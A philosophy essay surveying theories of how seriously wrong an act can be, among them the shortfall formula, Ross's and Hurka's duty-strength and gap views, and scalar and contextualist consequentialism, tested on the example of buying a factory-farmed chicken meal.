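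The same reasoning applies to a canteen whose only alternative to chicken is boiled cabbage. Suppose the cabbage would be better overall by 10 units, but most people struggle to face it, so its easiness is 0.3. Ordering the chicken then scores 3. If the cook adds a chickpea curry that is about as good overall as the cabbage and has an easiness of 0.9, ordering the chicken scores 9, though the bird suffers no more than before. The standard case is like the canteen with the curry, because the buyer can easily get good plant-based food. On this measure, her wrong may well be larger than her grandmother's would have been, because her grandmother had fewer such dishes to choose from.

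All these refinements require a number for how easy each option is to choose, and nobody knows how to obtain one. Most people can rank options by difficulty, but it is unclear what evidence would show that giving up chicken has an easiness of 0.6 rather than 0.3, even though the wrong would be twice as great at 0.6.

### Comparing acts in different situations

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart defined degrees of rightness by comparing acts in pairs. One act is more right than another in a given situation if the first would be right and the second wrong were they the agent's only options. This definition requires no scale of value, so people who reject consequentialism can use it too. Lockhart thought that degrees of rightness suited Ross's theory of duties especially well.

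In Gustafsson's first example, the definition ranks the acts worth 100, 99 and 0 in that order, but it would rank acts worth 100, 99 and 98 the same way. It shows that the chickpea curry is more right than the chicken, but not whether the difference is small, and someone who says "slightly wrong" wants to claim that it is.

Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, objects that Lockhart's definition cannot compare acts that people do in different situations. A woman who uses her phone in a cinema may act wrongly, but not as wrongly as one who uses it while driving a heavy lorry and causes a major accident. Nobody has to choose between these two acts, so we can't compare them by working out which would be right if they were the only options. Most comparisons of seriousness are like this. People who say that buying a chicken is less wrong than hitting a stranger aren't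 imagining someone who must do one or the other.

Brown's analysis, like Lockhart's, explains degrees of rightness in terms of other moral notions, but it is more general and can compare acts across situations. It fits well with Mill's remark that acts are right in proportion to the happiness they promote. The shortfall formula also passes Brown's test, provided that value is measured on the same scale in every situation. By putting her phone away, the woman in the cinema could have spared a few people some annoyance, and the driver could have spared people death and injury. We work out each shortfall within its own situation and then compare the results.

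But the same purchase can be much more wrong for one person than for another, because each shortfall depends on what else the agent could have done. If a teacher and a billionaire buy identical chicken meals, and the billionaire could have done a thousand times as much good with the rest of her money as the teacher could with hers, the billionaire's purchase is far more wrong under the formula.

### The buyer who keeps her money

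The buyer in the standard case is well off, so she too could do much more good in other ways than by changing her lunch. Suppose she could give most of her income to a charity that saves lives, whichever lunch she has. The values below are invented for illustration. Choosing chickpeas over chicken adds 1 unit of value, and giving the money away adds 1,000. The last column uses Gustafsson's area formula, with an easiness of 0.9 for eating chickpeas and keeping the money, and 0.1 for giving the money away with either lunch.

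| What she does | Value | Shortfall | Weighted by easiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats chickpeas, gives most of her income away | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Eats chicken, gives most of her income away | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Eats chickpeas, keeps her money | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Eats chicken, keeps her money | 0 | 1,001 | 100.9 |

Almost everyone is in one of the last two rows. On these numbers, the ordinary chicken-eater and the ordinary vegan both do something very seriously wrong. By contrast, someone who has given away most of her income and then has chicken for lunch does something only slightly wrong. So if a consequentialist measures wrongness by this formula and says that buying a chicken meal is slightly wrong, she is mistaken about nearly everyone who buys one.

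Weighting by easiness softens this only a little. It cuts the wrongness of keeping the money from 1,000 to 100, because giving it away is hard, but barely reduces the part due to the chicken, because choosing chickpeas is easy. The meal's share of the total wrongness rises from about one part in a thousand to nearly one in a hundred. Eriksson also suggests a threshold for blame, so that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, and proposes treating disputes about heroism as disputes about where that threshold lies. People who don't give away their income may then escape blame, but the threshold would separate the chicken-eater from the vegan only if it fell between 100 and 100.9.

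A natural and sensible reply is that the question was only about lunch. If we vary only the meal, the difference is 1, whether she keeps her money or gives it away. A burglar who empties a house and pockets a pen on the way out has done something very wrong, but taking the pen made it only slightly worse. Similarly, the chicken may be a small part of a large wrong.

But this reply compares the chicken with the chickpeas instead of with the best thing the buyer could have done, and it needs a reason for choosing that comparison. Eriksson considered letting wrongness be relative, so that an act is wrong to one degree compared with one alternative and to another degree compared with a different one. He saw that this doesn't help unless we have a way to decide which comparison matters. We can't use only the options a person is seriously considering, because a man who never thinks of ordering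 anything but beef or chicken would then do nothing wrong by choosing the better of the two. We can't use what most people do either, because where everyone eats factory-farmed chicken every day, one more such meal would not fall short at all.

Some consequentialists conclude that they should stop looking for the right comparison. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that they should judge acts only as better or worse. Howard-Snyder and Norcross (1993), in *A consequentialist case for rejecting the right*, had already concluded that a consequentialist can make no sense of wrongness. Sinhababu keeps the word "wrong" and lets wrongness come in degrees. On Norcross's view, given the numbers above, having the chicken is a little worse than having the chickpeas, and there is no further question of how wrong it is.

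The large total does not show that the chicken is a small matter. The figure of 1 was an assumption, and the true figure depends on how much a bird's suffering counts and on whether one purchase affects any bird. A small fraction of a large shortfall can also be large in itself. Suppose a man could save twenty lives by giving away most of his income, but he keeps the money and also kills a stranger. His shortfall is 21 lives, and the killing accounts for only one of them. If a small share made a wrong slight, killing someone would be a slight wrong for anyone rich enough to save many others.

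The example also counts against the formula. A man who keeps his money and kills nobody has a shortfall of 20, so the killer comes out only 5% worse than a law-abiding neighbour with the same income. Weighting by easiness helps, because not killing people is easy. If giving away the money has an easiness of 0.1 and not killing has an easiness of 1, the area formula gives the killer 3 and the neighbour 2. Most people will still find a ratio of three to two absurd. Some consequentialists insist that the neighbour's failure to give really is that bad. A consequentialist could also say that people are reacting to how dangerous and blameworthy the killer is. Someone who thinks the killing itself is a far graver wrong will want a measure that gives more weight to killing than to failing to save. The gap view can do this by comparing the strengths of duties instead of the values of outcomes.

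## Measuring a wrong by the duty it breaks

The shortfall formula counts causing a death and failing to prevent one as the same loss of value. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held instead that people have several duties of different strengths, and that the duty not to injure anyone is stricter than the duty to help. If he was right, the seriousness of a wrong can depend on which duty the agent breaks as well as on how much good she fails to do.

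### Ross's duties and their strengths

Ross was arguing against the consequentialism of the philosopher G. E. Moore. Suppose a man can keep a promise to Alice, which will give her 1,000 units of good, or break it and give 1,001 units to Bob, whom he has promised nothing. On Moore's theory, he should break the promise. Ross thought that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it, even if the 1,001 units would go to Alice instead of Bob.

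A follower of Moore can answer that broken promises weaken people's trust in each other, so keeping the promise does more good. Ross replied that even if we count this loss of trust and suppose that breaking the promise would still do slightly more good, we won't think the promise has lapsed. He also imagined two men dying alone together. A promise between them still binds, though breaking it could not affect anyone's trust in promises.

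Ross compared duties to forces. Gravity pulls a body in a certain direction with a certain strength, but how the body moves depends on all the forces on it. Several duties can bear on one act, and the right act is the one with the best balance of duties fulfilled over duties broken. Someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should make it up to the other person.

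Ross thought that the duties to keep promises, repair the wrongs one has done and return services are very strict. He also gave the duty not to injure people priority over the duty to help them, since we may not, in general, kill one person to keep another alive or steal from one to give alms to another. Beyond this, he thought there could be no general rules for comparing duties. He held that we compare two duties in a particular case much as we judge a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, and that we can easily be mistaken.

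In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka argues that we can do rough arithmetic with the strengths of duties, because the intuitions we use to rank duties also give us their rough sizes. The duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. Ross's theory requires rough sizes anyway, because we sometimes have to discount a duty that an act will only probably fulfil, or add up several duties on the same side. We can also get a number from a threshold. If killing an innocent person is permissible only when it saves at least twenty lives, the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save twenty lives.

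A consequentialist might try to get the same results by treating some acts as bad in themselves and including this badness in the value of the outcome. According to Hooker's *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* (2021), the philosopher Derek Parfit explored this idea in his last book. If breaking a promise is bad in itself, its badness can outweigh a slightly greater benefit, and Ross's example no longer counts against the theory.

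Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) had already described a case that causes trouble for this repair. The Mafia tell a surgeon that they will kill five of his patients unless he cuts up a healthy young man. If killings are bad in themselves, the surgeon should comply, because refusing leads to five killings and complying leads to one. Thomson thinks he obviously should not. Someone who follows Ross can agree with her, because the surgeon's duty not to kill the young man can be much stronger than his duty to stop other people from killing.

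### The strength of the duty or the size of the gap

Many wrong acts break a duty and fulfil none. The stronger the duty such an act breaks, the more seriously wrong the act is. The wrongness of acts that also fulfil a duty is harder to measure, and Hurka distinguishes two ways to measure it. On the absolute strength view, only the strength of the broken duty matters. On the gap view, the wrongness depends on how much stronger the broken duty is than the fulfilled one.

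In his numerical example, one act breaks a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another breaks a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. Suppose the first act is Dora stealing money to repay a loan, and the second is Ed breaking a promise to help his sister move house to post a letter for a neighbour.

| | Duty broken | Duty fulfilled | Absolute strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
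| Dora | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Ed | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Dora's act is the more serious on the absolute strength view, and Ed's is the more serious on the gap view.

The gap view works better when the duty is to do good. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning, but you save only six because you don't want to miss the start of a television programme. On the absolute strength view, this is as wrong as saving nobody. That is hard to believe if the six were among the ten, and Hurka finds it hard to believe even if they were in a different lake and you chose them because they would take less time. On the gap view, as on the shortfall formula, you fall short by four lives.

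He rejects a proportional version, much as Eriksson rejected ratios of value, because it would make giving a child one sweet instead of two worse than saving six people instead of ten.

The gap view can also take account of permissions. Suppose morality lets you choose one unit of happiness for yourself over as many as five for other people, but no more. If you take your one unit when you could have given others ten, the absolute strength view measures the wrong by all ten. Hurka thinks we should subtract the five you were free to withhold, which leaves five.

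If the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save twenty lives, the man who keeps his money and kills a stranger has 20 added to his score for the killing, not 1. His total is then 40, and his neighbour's is 20. If both men are also permitted to favour themselves over fifteen of the twenty people they could have saved, their scores fall to 25 and 5. These scores are much closer to what most people think than the 21 and 20 given by the shortfall formula.

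### When someone breaks a prohibition

The gap view is less convincing when someone does what a duty forbids, as Dora does when she steals. On the gap view, paying off the loan makes her theft much less serious, because the duty to pay one's debts is substantial. Hurka, who got this kind of case from the philosopher Brad Cokelet, doesn't think the repayment makes this much difference.

Hurka makes the same point about a doctor who kidnaps a homeless man, kills him and uses his organs to save five patients. The duty to save five people is strong, so on the gap view the killing should be considerably less serious than an ordinary murder. Hurka thinks the doctor should feel hardly less guilty than any other murderer, and that a court would reduce the sentence only slightly. Philosophers who condemn the transplant have not thought it any less wrong to push someone in front of a runaway trolley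 to stop it from hitting five people. They hold this even though the push itself saves the five, whereas the doctor still has to transplant the organs after the killing.

Guilt and punishment are imperfect evidence of how wrong an act is. A doctor who kills to save his patients has a better motive than most murderers, so he may deserve somewhat less blame for a reason unrelated to the strength of his duties. This supports Hurka's view, because if part of the small reduction in blame comes from the doctor's motive, even less of it can come from the lives he saved.

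Excessive self-defence is a less clear case. Suppose you may do an attacker somewhat more harm than he threatens to do you, and you knowingly do him twice as much as you may. On the gap view, only the harm beyond what was permitted counts. Hurka doubts that this is right if you acted out of malice and not in a panic. But breaking a mugger's arm when you were allowed to break only his finger still seems less serious than breaking a passer-by's arm. This suggests that the permission makes the act less wrong, even if we shouldn't subtract all of the permitted harm.

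He puts less weight on the case of Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play has to kill his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon's duties to her as a father and to the expedition as its leader are roughly equal, so on the gap view killing her can't be seriously wrong. Aeschylus thought it horribly wrong, as did the philosopher Bernard Williams. Some philosophers deny that every option in a choice can be wrong, and others think this happens only under moral views we no longer accept, on which duties aren't weighed at all. On Ross's theory, if the two duties were equal, Agamemnon would presumably do nothing wrong whichever he chose.

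### Mixing the two measures

So far the cases favour the absolute strength view for prohibitions. But this view, like Donagan's account of duties with built-in exceptions, has the awkward result that killing one person to save five is no less serious than killing one to save two. If saving twenty people would justify killing one, a doctor who kills one person to save nineteen does something just as wrong as a doctor who kills one and saves nobody.

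A defender of the absolute strength view can say that the doctor who saves more people has a better motive, or can't be sure where the threshold lies. Hurka answers with an example in which all the doctors know they are acting wrongly and kill only because someone pays them. He still thinks killing to save nineteen is less serious than killing to save two.

He therefore proposes a mixed view, on which the seriousness of breaking a prohibition depends partly on the strength of the duty and partly on the gap. If a doctor kills one person to save five when only saving twenty would justify it, the killing is as serious as failing to save twenty people on the absolute strength view, fifteen on the gap view, and seventeen and a half on an even mix of the two. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

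| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 20 | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The mixed view explains why saving five people makes the transplant only slightly less wrong. But we can't tell from the cases how to weight the two measures, and the choice matters. If absolute strength gets three-quarters of the weight, killing to save nineteen scores 15.25 instead of 10.5.

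Hurka concludes that the seriousness of failing to do enough good depends only on the size of the gap, while the seriousness of breaking a prohibition depends on both the gap and the strength of the duty. He admits that this is untidy, because it treats two kinds of duty differently and uses two measures for one of them. He has no decisive argument against someone who prefers a unified theory and applies the gap view to everything. He also grants that other people may not share his intuitions, and that intuitions about seriousness, which we rely on less often, may deserve less weight than intuitions about right and wrong.

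### Parfit's slightly wrong killing

On the gap view, killing someone can be only slightly wrong. Hurka reports that Parfit accepted a result of this kind in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). Parfit called it only "slightly wrong" to kill one person when this saves just one life too few to make the killing permissible, and thought there was only a weak moral reason not to do it.

This is easier to accept than it sounds, because few people would say that twenty is exactly the right threshold, and it would be strange if the twentieth life turned a terrible act into a permissible one. On the gap view, the seriousness of the killing falls steadily as the number of lives saved rises, and reaches zero at the threshold. On an even mix, it drops from 10.5 to zero when the doctor saves a twentieth person.

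Hurka accepts the drop. He thinks when an act breaks a prohibition, the fact that it is wrong matters in a way that it doesn't when someone merely does too little good. Saving nineteen people when you should have saved twenty is a wrong of size 1. Killing someone to save nineteen when you should have either saved twenty or not killed at all is a wrong of size 10.5, because the strength of the duty not to kill also counts.

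He means that the killing is more serious, not that an act's wrongness is an extra reason not to do it. The reasons against the killing are the same as before. The increase in seriousness can also be small. If someone breaks a minor promise to do slightly too little good, the duty that comes into play is only the weak duty to keep that promise.

Hurka's most intuitive point against Parfit is that a person who kills someone without justification should surely feel more than slight guilt. Parfit's defenders can reply with Ross's idea of compunction, which someone who rightly kills one person to save twenty should presumably still feel strongly. The doctor who kills one to save nineteen should feel the same compunction and a little guilt, which explains why his act seems so grave without any sudden drop in wrongness at the threshold. This reply works better for feelings than for blame, because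 the patient's family would not accept that a doctor who knew the killing was unjustified deserved hardly any.

If the moral reason against a slightly wrong act is weak, a person may have good enough reasons to do it anyway. Parfit (2016) argues in *Conflicting reasons* that we sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly, and that those who reject act consequentialism may have to admit that we sometimes have sufficient impartial reasons to do so too. Examples could include the doctor who saves nineteen people and a man who knows that eating chicken is slightly wrong but thinks he has reason enough to eat it.

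### How strict a claim is

None of this explains where the strength of a duty comes from. Thomson offers an explanation for duties that correspond to claims, meaning rights that one person holds against another. She thinks a claim is stricter the worse its infringement would make things for the person who holds it. Stealing fifty pounds from a pensioner who needs it for heating therefore infringes a stricter claim than stealing the same amount from a millionaire. On her view, it makes no difference whether the claim comes from a promise. Ross, by contrast, counted the duty to keep promises among the especially strict ones.

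Thomson tests her principle with two men, A and B. If you kick A in the shin, he will have a bruise and some brief pain. B has a strange disease, and a kick in the shin will kill him. Cutting off someone's legs is so wrong because it cripples him for life, which suggests that a wrong takes on the gravity of the further wrongs we do by committing it. B's claim not to be kicked is therefore at least as strict as his claim not to be killed, rather than as weak as A's claim not to be kicked.

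She makes the same point with a doorbell. Normally nobody has a claim against your pressing your own doorbell. But if someone has wired it to a battery and to a man called Nicholas, so that pressing it will kill him, Nicholas has a very strict claim against your pressing it.

So the buyer of the chicken meal can't defend herself by pointing out how ordinary it is to hand a cashier a few pounds. If paying really does cause a bird weeks of pain, we have to weigh that pain.

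Thomson also limits what can justify infringing a claim. Suppose that kicking A would give a small satisfaction to each of many people. She doesn't think these satisfactions add up to a justification, however many there are. At least one person's gain must be large enough to justify the kick by itself. If chickens have claims against being hurt, then on this view the pleasure of a million diners is no better a defence for hurting them than the pleasure of one.

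### The chicken meal on each measure

The buyer in the standard case gains the extra pleasure of eating chicken rather than chickpeas. That pleasure weighs against the duty she breaks, whether we think she is permitted to please herself or, as Ross was inclined to think, has a weak duty to produce pleasure, even her own. The shopkeeper's income doesn't help justify her purchase, because he would have sold her the chickpeas instead. The numbers in this table are invented.

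| | Duty broken | Weight on the other side | Absolute strength | Gap | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak duty, ordinary pleasure | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Strong duty, ordinary pleasure | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19 | 19.5 |
| Strong duty, almost outweighed | 20 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

The last row could describe a man with a bowel disease who can digest very little besides chicken, and whose need for it almost justifies buying it. On the gap view, buying it is slightly wrong, while on the mixed view it is about half as serious a wrong as it would be if he had no excuse. If his duty were only to do good, for example by joining a boycott, only the gap would count and his wrong would be slight.

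The buyer in the standard case, by contrast, has good alternatives and only a weak reason to buy the chicken. All three measures then give almost the same result, so choosing between them does little to settle how wrong her purchase is. It can be slightly wrong only if the duty she breaks is weak, but if that duty were weaker than her reason to enjoy the meal, buying the chicken would be permissible. A duty can meet both conditions, though the range is narrower for someone who loves chicken and can hardly bear chickpeas.

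One way to measure the strength of the duty would be to look for its threshold, as with killing one person to save twenty. Thomson thinks it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. That makes the duty not to kill chickens look much weaker than the duty not to kill people, and she in fact thinks a chicken has no claim not to be killed for someone's dinner. But this test only compares chickens with other chickens. A farmer who would kill one bird to save two might still think each bird's life matters much more than anyone's lunch.

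Thomson's own account of strictness doesn't favour the buyer of a factory-farmed bird. She thinks that causing an animal pain is quite different from killing it. Other things being equal, she considers hurting an animal worse than hurting a human adult, because an animal can't think past the pain to what comes after it, as a person can. She mentions this only briefly and doesn't try to show that animals have claims. If they have a claim against being hurt, her principle makes that claim strict whenever the pain is bad for the animal, and weeks of pain in legs that can't carry its weight are very bad for a bird.

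On this account, the buyer's wrong could still be slight if her purchase made things little or no worse for any bird. Her purchase would then be like pressing a doorbell connected to nothing, or to a wire so long and faulty that pressing it would hardly ever hurt anyone.

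## Theories without a sharp line between right and wrong

The shortfall formula and the gap view both measure how far an act lies past the line between right and wrong. Some consequentialists deny that there is such a line. Other philosophers think there is a grey area, where an act is partly right and partly wrong or where neither word clearly applies. "Eating meat is slightly wrong" means something different on each of these views, and it is never strictly true on the view that there is no line.

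### The argument against a cut-off

Deontologists care whether an act is a lie or a killing, and an act usually either is a lie or isn't. Consequentialists care how much good an act does, which comes in degrees. Norcross concludes that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that come in degrees, such as "better" and "worse".

His main example is about charity. Suppose well-off people ought to give a tenth of their income to the poor. Smith can't decide between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones, who earns the same, can't decide between 11% and 12%. For each of them, one per cent is $5,000. If you have time to persuade only one of them to give the larger amount, a utilitarian won't mind which you choose, because the poor get an extra $5,000 either way, even though only Smith would be doing wrong by giving the smaller amount.

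He then changes the example slightly. Suppose both men ought to give $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. A utilitarian would rather talk to Jones, because $1,001 is at stake with him and only $1,000 with Smith. If the line between right and wrong mattered in itself, getting Smith across it should be worth more than the extra dollar.

Norcross also argues that any line between right and wrong would be arbitrary, even one that counts only the best act as right. We treat winning a race as special, but we also give medals to the first three runners, and we could just as easily honour all three equally.

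Even a line that isn't arbitrary may not matter much. Norcross thinks there is a real difference between a good world and a bad one, because a world's experiences can be better or worse, on balance, than no experience at all. He imagines two gods, each about to toss a coin to decide which of two worlds to create. Bart will create either a very slightly good world or a very slightly bad one. Lisa will create either a modestly good world or a spectacularly good one. If you could persuade only one of them to choose the better world, you should obviously talk to Lisa, though only Bart's choice crosses the line between good and bad.

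Norcross calls his position scalar, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Slote. On this view, the only moral facts about a person's options are how they rank from best to worst and how much better each is than the next. If a doctor could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a distant village, the best thing he can do is go. He isn't required to go, but he isn't "completely unstained morally" if he stays home.

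On the scalar view, it is never strictly true that buying the chicken meal is slightly wrong. The closest true claim is that it is slightly worse than buying the chickpea curry. If one person calls the purchase a small wrong and another calls it bad but permissible, the scalar view implies that they have nothing left to disagree about once they agree on how much worse it is. Anyone who thinks these are different opinions has a reason to doubt the view.

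### Whether the argument works

In *The rejection of scalar consequentialism* (2009), Rob Lawlor objects that we can derive an all-or-nothing property from one that comes in degrees. In Lawlor's example of a long jump competition, which Sinhababu discusses, jumps can be longer or shorter, but someone who wins by a metre is no more the winner than someone who wins by a centimetre. So the fact that goodness comes in degrees doesn't show that rightness does.

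Gerald Lang objects that the story about Smith and Jones proves too much, as McElwee (2022) explains in *Right and Wrong*. Suppose you can move either Smith from 9% to 10% or Jones from 10% to 11%. If you persuade Smith, the two men's gifts will be equally good, and if you persuade Jones, his will be better than Smith's. A utilitarian with time for only one conversation won't care about this difference either. By Norcross's reasoning, facts about which acts are better than others shouldn't matter, but those are the only moral facts about acts that he wants to keep. Sinhababu, who defends a scalar theory himself, accepts the objection and doesn't use the argument.

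The line between right and wrong could also matter to Smith without mattering to anyone trying to persuade him. If he ought to give 10%, then giving 9% is a mistake, because the reasons for giving more were decisive. The money he gives does no less good because of the mistake, so a bystander who wants to help the poor has no special reason to prevent the mistake. But Smith has to decide what to do, and it seems sensible for him to wonder whether he is about to make a mistake.

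The objection that the line is arbitrary is harder to answer, because answering it requires a good reason for putting the line in one place and not another.

### Drawing the line at "good enough"

Satisficing consequentialists hold that an act is right if its results are good enough, even when another act would have better results. A person can therefore do more than her duty, which would be impossible if she always had to do the best she could. What counts as good enough can depend on the size of the sacrifice and the amount of good at stake. Norcross's doctor might be allowed to stay at home when going would endanger his life, but if he could save the villagers by sending them a box of tablets, he would have to send it.

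Norcross complains that satisficers, like those who require the best option, assume that "a moral miss is as good as a mile". McElwee calls this a straw man. A satisficer has to rank the options before she can decide which are good enough, and she can still say that some wrong options are much worse than others.

This could help someone who thinks eating the chicken meal is slightly wrong. Under the shortfall formula, the ordinary vegan and the ordinary chicken-eater both act seriously wrongly, because neither gives her income away. If an ordinary person instead does enough by eating the chickpeas and keeping her money, then on the numbers invented earlier the vegan does nothing wrong and the chicken-eater falls short by one unit.

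But drawing the line between right and wrong at a total amount of good has strange results. Someone who gives most of her income away and eats the chicken produces 1,000 units of good, which is above the line, so she does nothing wrong by eating it. A man who saves twenty lives with his money and then kills a stranger has still saved a net nineteen lives. If keeping the money and saving nobody would have been good enough, then he also does nothing wrong, which is absurd.

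Howard-Snyder (2016) describes a case that raises the same problem but involves no killing. You can press one of ten buttons. The first saves one person, the second saves two, and so on, and you sacrifice nothing by pressing any of them. She thinks it would be perverse to press the ninth button. Saving nine people does a lot of good, but it isn't good enough when saving ten is just as easy.

A satisficer can reply that people may fall short of the best only when doing better would require some sacrifice. This gives the right answer about the buttons, and it would require the generous killer to leave the stranger alone. But the buyer in the standard case would give up little by having the curry, so giving a lot of money to charity wouldn't make buying the chicken permissible.

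That still leaves the question of how large a cost excuses someone from doing better. McElwee favours a suggestion by Richard Yetter Chappell, who puts the line where a typical person would begin to deserve blame for doing so little. The line need not be exact. A fairly well-off person who gives away half his income clearly does enough, and one who gives a pittance clearly doesn't. As we consider larger and larger gifts, McElwee doesn't expect our answer about whether they are enough to change suddenly from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". He would distrust any theory that produced an exact percentage. Most everyday words have vague boundaries, and we use them without trouble.

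Treating the line as fuzzy is a good reply to the claim that every line is arbitrary, since it is not arbitrary to say that half is enough and a tiny amount isn't. It is less helpful about small wrongs. If an act is more wrong the further it falls below the line, the slightest wrongs are the ones closest to the line, and a fuzzy line leaves us least sure that those are wrong at all.

### Whether morality makes demands

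Norcross denies that morality demands anything, which is more radical than denying a sharp line between right and wrong. Mason (2025), in *Degrees and Demands*, denies only the sharp line. She finds it crazy to call one act right and a very slightly worse one wrong.

To explain how there could be moral reasons without demands, she imagines a doctor who never tells patients what to do. The doctor says that an operation to remove a tumour has a 90% long-term survival rate, that without it the patient will almost certainly die within a year, and that the choice is the patient's. Norcross thinks moral reasons work in much the same way. They count for and against options, some more strongly than others, but nobody has to follow them.

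Mason points out that the doctor holds back because patients have authority over their own lives. If the patient were an unconscious child who would almost certainly die without the operation, the doctor would overrule parents who refused it. In Mason's view, this is because the doctor must save the child and the parents must not interfere, not just because there are good reasons to save the child.

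Norcross expects people to feel this way and tries to explain it. We tend to think about easy choices, such as whether to help an old woman across the road or mug her, where one option is so much better that we call it right and the other wrong. People also find it easier to follow instructions than to weigh reasons, and a society that believes in right and wrong may be happier than one that doesn't. Mason agrees that easy cases can hide the lack of a sharp line, but she thinks morality really does demand that we not mug the old woman.

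McElwee makes a similar objection. He grants that the scalar view can guide action, and in one way better than its rivals. A magazine that named only the best car would be little use to someone who couldn't afford it, whereas a full ranking would also show her the next best. But on the scalar view, morality only recommends acts and never requires them. Someone who thinks of walking away from a drowning child feels that she must not, and McElwee thinks that a theory without this "must" leaves out something central to morality. Both he and Mason explain the "must" in terms of the blame people deserve for doing what they must not.

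Norcross can reply that he still regards leaving the child as much worse than saving it, and that we are feeling how much worse it is. This explains why the feeling is strong, but it doesn't obviously explain why we feel that we *must* act. As Mason notes, eating cornflakes when you could have had a gourmet meal may also be a much worse choice, yet we can only shrug at it.

Mason thinks that demands come in degrees. A parent who says "you must do your homework tonight" means it, but she demands it less strongly than when she says "you must not accept friend requests from strangers on the internet". Someone may feel that she must try to be kinder to a difficult mother-in-law, and feel much more strongly that she must report a colleague who is sexually harassing students.

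Mason thinks there is a grey area between acts that deserve praise and acts that deserve blame. Helping an old person most of the way across the road and leaving them to walk the last few yards is slightly less good than going all the way, but it would be silly to call it wrong. The earlier you leave them, the less praise you deserve, and at some point you begin to deserve blame. She calls this a rough sketch and doesn't explain how to measure the strength of a demand.

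Her view gives "slightly wrong" a plain meaning. The buyer must not buy the chicken meal, but this "must" has something like the force of the one in "you must do your homework", which is weaker than the one in "you must not mug people". This is close to saying that the buyer breaks a weak duty. The view doesn't explain why the requirement to stop paying for weeks of a bird's pain should be so weak.

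### "Wrong" as a word like "tall"

In *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) still finds a use for the word "wrong". An act is right if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and wrong if it is worse. The conversation in which the word is used determines which alternative is appropriate. The chapter *Contextualism* sets out this account and extends it to harm, so that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have.

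Suppose someone could save up to ten people from a burning building, but only at great risk. In most conversations we take such risks into account, so we wouldn't call it wrong to save fewer than ten. In a conversation among people who think everyone must always do the best they can, the appropriate alternative would be to save all ten, and saving fewer would be wrong.

This gives one answer to what we should compare the chicken meal with. If the buyer's friends are discussing whether to have chicken or chickpeas, chickpeas are the appropriate alternative, and they can truly say that buying the chicken is slightly wrong if it is slightly worse. If they are discussing whether she should give away most of her income, they can truly say that she does something seriously wrong whichever lunch she has. A family that has never considered giving up chicken may truly say that buying it isn't wrong.

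McElwee objects to the last kind of result. If everyone in a conversation is a libertarian who thinks we owe strangers nothing, they are mistaken, even in that conversation. The family may likewise be missing something. If a daughter persuaded them to stop, they would probably say that they had been wrong before, not that they now meant something different by "wrong".

He also points out that Norcross now relies on risk, difficulty and sacrifice to determine the appropriate alternative, the same features satisficers use to draw their line. If these features can make a standard non-arbitrary within a conversation, it isn't clear why they can't do so for everyone.

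It is also unclear how much of the claim that morality makes no demands is compatible with Norcross's account of right and wrong. He could mean that right and wrong aren't part of fundamental consequentialism, and that his account of them is an addition to it. But consequentialists who require the best act, or a good enough one, could say the same of their accounts, and the scalar view would then give us no reason to prefer his.

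Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that it is hard to specify either the context or the appropriate alternative. He would avoid the problem by not calling any alternative appropriate. On this kind of view, we would say that buying the chicken is wrong *rather than buying the chickpeas*, not simply that it is wrong. Norcross replied to him and three other critics in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), suggesting that the two positions are quite close. But stating the comparison only makes it explicit and doesn't tell the buyer which comparison she should care about.

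### Degrees of rightness as well as wrongness

Sinhababu thinks Norcross gives up too much. Sinhababu keeps rightness and wrongness but makes both continuous, like heat. He imagines that Betsy has promised to see a documentary about Stalin's purges with her friend Daniel. She texts him to cancel and plays video games instead, and he watches the film alone. That was wrong, but it would have been worse to burgle his house while he was out, or to keep her promise and blow up the cinema. The moral difference between keeping the promise and breaking it is tiny compared with the difference between breaking it and killing everyone at the cinema.

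Sinhababu thinks that rightness varies in the same way. Suppose Leif saves a drowning child by throwing it the only life preserver, and Inga saves another by jumping into a stormy sea. Leif might say that his act was right but hers was more right. English speakers find "righter" ungrammatical, but Sinhababu's Croatian friends tell him that their language has single words for "righter" and "rightest".

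McElwee doubts that the awkwardness of "more right" is an accident of English. If an act is wrong when it deserves blame, then one act can be more wrong than another because it deserves more blame. But right acts deserve no blame, so one can't be more right than another by deserving less.

Sinhababu compares calling an act right with calling a building tall. A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan, and there is no fact about its tallness beyond its height. Similarly, if Toby gives 40% of his income to charity, most people would say that he acts rightly. But if he is choosing between 40% and 50%, and would give up only unimportant comforts for the extra 10%, Sinhababu is tempted to say that only 50% is right. McElwee is not, and thinks most people would call both gifts permissible and the larger one better, whatever options someone mentioned.

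He also sees a danger in making rightness depend on which options people have in mind. Someone who wanted a less demanding morality could avoid thinking about better options. For example, a diner could keep her lunch from being wrong by not reading the vegetarian half of the menu.

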